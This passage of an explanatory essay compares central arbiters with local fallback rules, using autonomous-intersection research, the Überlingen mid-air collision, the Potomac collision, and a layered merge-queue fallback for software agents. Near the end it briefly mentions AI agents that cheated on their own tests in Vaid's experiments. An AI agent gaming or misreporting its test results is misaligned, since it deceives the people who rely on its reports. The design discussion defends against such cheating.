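Dresner and Stone argue that the system could still be safer than today's roads. If a typical accident now involves one car and accidents under the system involved 3.23, the same number of cars would crash if accidents were about 70% rarer. They cite a report attributing more than 95% of accidents to drivers. If only the other 5% still happened, and each involved 3.23 cars, 84% fewer cars would crash.

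That calculation assumes the software introduces no new accidents. The experiments also tested only failures in cars, not in the manager. If the manager stops sending messages, cars without a reservation stay out of the junction and those already crossing can continue. But if a fault makes it reserve the same space for two cars, each will ignore the other as they approach, and the manager may not send an emergency message until they have crashed.

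Even a working intersection manager may not be able to prevent collisions between cars already in the intersection. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) describes a car that loses power partway across. Another car could turn to avoid it, but might hit a third car if it mispredicts that car's path. There may also be no free space to turn into.

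Au and colleagues have the intersection manager plan for breakdowns before it lets a car enter. For each request, it simulates failures such as a burst tyre or a stuck accelerator and works out which other cars should stop and which way they should steer. It grants the reservation only if it finds a plan for every failure on its list and can reserve the space those plans need. This probably means rejecting more cars. The manager also can't plan for every possible failure, and the researchers saw no obvious way to do that without letting only one car cross at a time.

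### Opposite orders over Überlingen

An arbiter and a local rule can each be safe alone but cause a disaster if some agents follow one and some follow the other. This happened on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

Air traffic controllers are central arbiters, and those in Zurich were responsible for both planes. Each plane also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft and works without the controller. When two planes with TCAS get too close, their computers coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

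BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute. Both planes were at about 36,000 feet:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins ordering a descent | Stays level |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
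| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Continues to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Continues to descend | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the crew continues to descend | Continues to descend |
| 21:35:32 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about the TCAS orders. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS had ordered it, but he didn't hear them because another plane was calling him on a different frequency.

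Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the planes would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS orders. The controller's order came too late to maintain the required separation, but it might also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they hit.

TCAS can reverse its orders if one crew does the opposite of what it orders. It didn't reverse them here because both planes were descending together and the conditions for a reversal weren't met. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the orders, and Eurocontrol's analysis found that the reversal could have saved the planes if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

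### Why the local order now wins

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The BFU found that the international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory. One document warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, but another left them free to use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS.

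Three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS orders unless following them was too dangerous, even if a controller gave a contrary order before, during or after the TCAS order. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a history of the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave TCAS orders precedence in November 2003. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's view that TCAS orders come before everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

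One reason for this rule is that TCAS has newer information. It recalculated the time to the planes' closest approach every second, while the controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. The two planes' systems also coordinated their first orders directly, which ensured those orders were compatible.

A fixed precedence rule also works when messages don't get through. Existing procedures barred controllers from redirecting a plane once its pilot reported following TCAS, but this controller never heard the report. If both crews had known that TCAS took precedence over the controller, they could have chosen compatible actions without hearing from him again.

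The rule gives the local system control only in an emergency. At high altitude, TCAS issues an order when the planes are about 35 seconds from their closest approach. The controller decides who goes first until then, and again once the danger has passed.

### Handing responsibility to a pilot

Controllers can also deliberately hand responsibility to a pilot through pilot-applied visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft must keep clear of it. This lets controllers handle more traffic, but it depends on the pilot seeing the right aircraft and judging its path correctly.

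On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists extensive use of visual separation among the safety issues. It also discusses the limits of relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, including when they wear night vision goggles.

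The NTSB's summary of its findings, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, blames a combination of failures for the collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had put a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, and the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The helicopter's crew didn't keep clear of the jet and flew above the route's maximum altitude. The tower had combined two control positions, which increased the staff's workload, and neither crew received a safety alert.

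The arbiter handed over a difficult task while keeping a layout that left little room for mistakes, so the accident doesn't show that local control is always more dangerous than central control. A roundabout also relies on drivers to judge gaps by sight, but its design slows them down first.

The NTSB found that the collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft was too limited to warn the crews effectively. Such systems suppress some alerts near the ground, and the board asked the FAA to study whether they could safely issue those alerts at lower altitudes. It also recommended separating helicopter routes vertically from airplane paths, which would reduce the need for anyone to yield.

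### Planning a fallback for software agents

An agent system also needs a rule for contradictory instructions. For software merges, the safest choice is usually to let a refusal win, so a change doesn't merge if either the merge queue, which acts as the arbiter, or a required local test rejects it. Planes can't use this rule because they can't stop in mid-air, and it could also be harmful for agents that must buy, deliver or repair something urgently.

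Agents must also agree on whether the arbiter is working. A network fault might cut off two agents while the others still receive its orders. If those two switch to a yielding rule, some agents will be following the rule while others follow the arbiter, as the two crews did over Überlingen. The component that controls access to the shared resource is often the best place to make the switch, because every agent has to go through it.

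A regular signal from the arbiter can show that it is running, but not that it is working properly. In Zurich, technicians had switched the controller's radar to a reduced mode for maintenance. This turned off the visual collision warning, and BFU found that the system gave him no notice that the warning was off. Most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed didn't fully know which functions were unavailable in that mode.

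Rehearsing failures under realistic conditions can expose problems like this. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked during smaller power cuts, so rehearsing only small failures would probably not have revealed the backlog. A company could switch off its agents' arbiter on an ordinary working day to see whether the agents can still finish their work.

The fallback should also not depend on the part that failed. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger to the two planes and tried 11 times to phone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the main phone lines. They could have broadcast a warning on an emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom they couldn't reach.

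### A layered design for the online shop

The online shop could use four layers to protect its main branch:

1. Agents work in separate copies of the code and mostly in different files, so that fewer changes conflict.
2. A merge queue normally tests each change and decides the order.
3. If the queue fails, agents merge one at a time in order of their pull request numbers and run the tests on their own machines.
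4. If the repository fails too, agents keep working in their own copies, and nothing merges.

The repository controls the switch between the queue and the fallback. It keeps a record that every agent can read, such as "queue, 12", and accepts a merge only if the merge carries the current number. The queue sends the repository a signal every minute. If none arrives for five minutes, the repository changes the record to "fallback, 13".

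During the fallback, the repository accepts a merge only from the agent whose turn it is, and only if the main branch hasn't changed since that agent ran its tests. An agent goes to the back of the line if its tests fail or if it hasn't merged within 30 minutes. This prevents a stalled agent from blocking everyone and avoids a repeat of the earlier deadlock between agents 3 and 4.

Suppose the queue crashes just after merging agent 1's change:

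| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The queue merges agent 1's sorting change and crashes. |
| 10:05 | The repository switches to "fallback, 13". |
| 10:20 | Agent 2 has reworked the sorting line to fit agent 1's version, and merges. |
| 10:28 | Agent 3 tests its lookup function and merges. |
| 10:36 | Agent 4's tests fail because the function returns a list, not a dictionary. No one else is waiting, so it starts repairing its code. |
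| 10:40 | The queue restarts and tries to merge agent 2's original change. The repository refuses because the request carries the number 12. |
| 10:50 | Agent 4 merges its repaired change, and the repository switches to "queue, 14". |
| 11:00 | The queue finishes testing the whole main branch, and the shop can release the code. |

The repository waits until no agent has a turn before it returns control, so the queue and the agents never set the order at the same time.

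The shop releases nothing to customers during the outage, because a release is harder to undo than a merge. The queue's final test also checks the agents, which ran their own tests and could have made a mistake or cheated like the agents in Vaid's experiments.

Under the fallback, the repository still acts as a small central arbiter, as git did for Carlini's agents. This doesn't add another way for merging to stop, because nothing can merge without the repository anyway.

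A queue that keeps running but approves bad changes is harder to handle than one that stops, because it still sends its regular signals. Agents could report when a fresh copy of the main branch fails a test. The repository would then rerun the test and pause merging if it failed again. Without the second run, one agent with a faulty machine could stop everyone else from merging.

The fallback is also slow. If each change takes eight minutes, 100 agents would need more than 13 hours to merge one change each. That is acceptable for a short outage, but during a longer one the shop would need to merge only the urgent changes and hold the rest until the queue works again.
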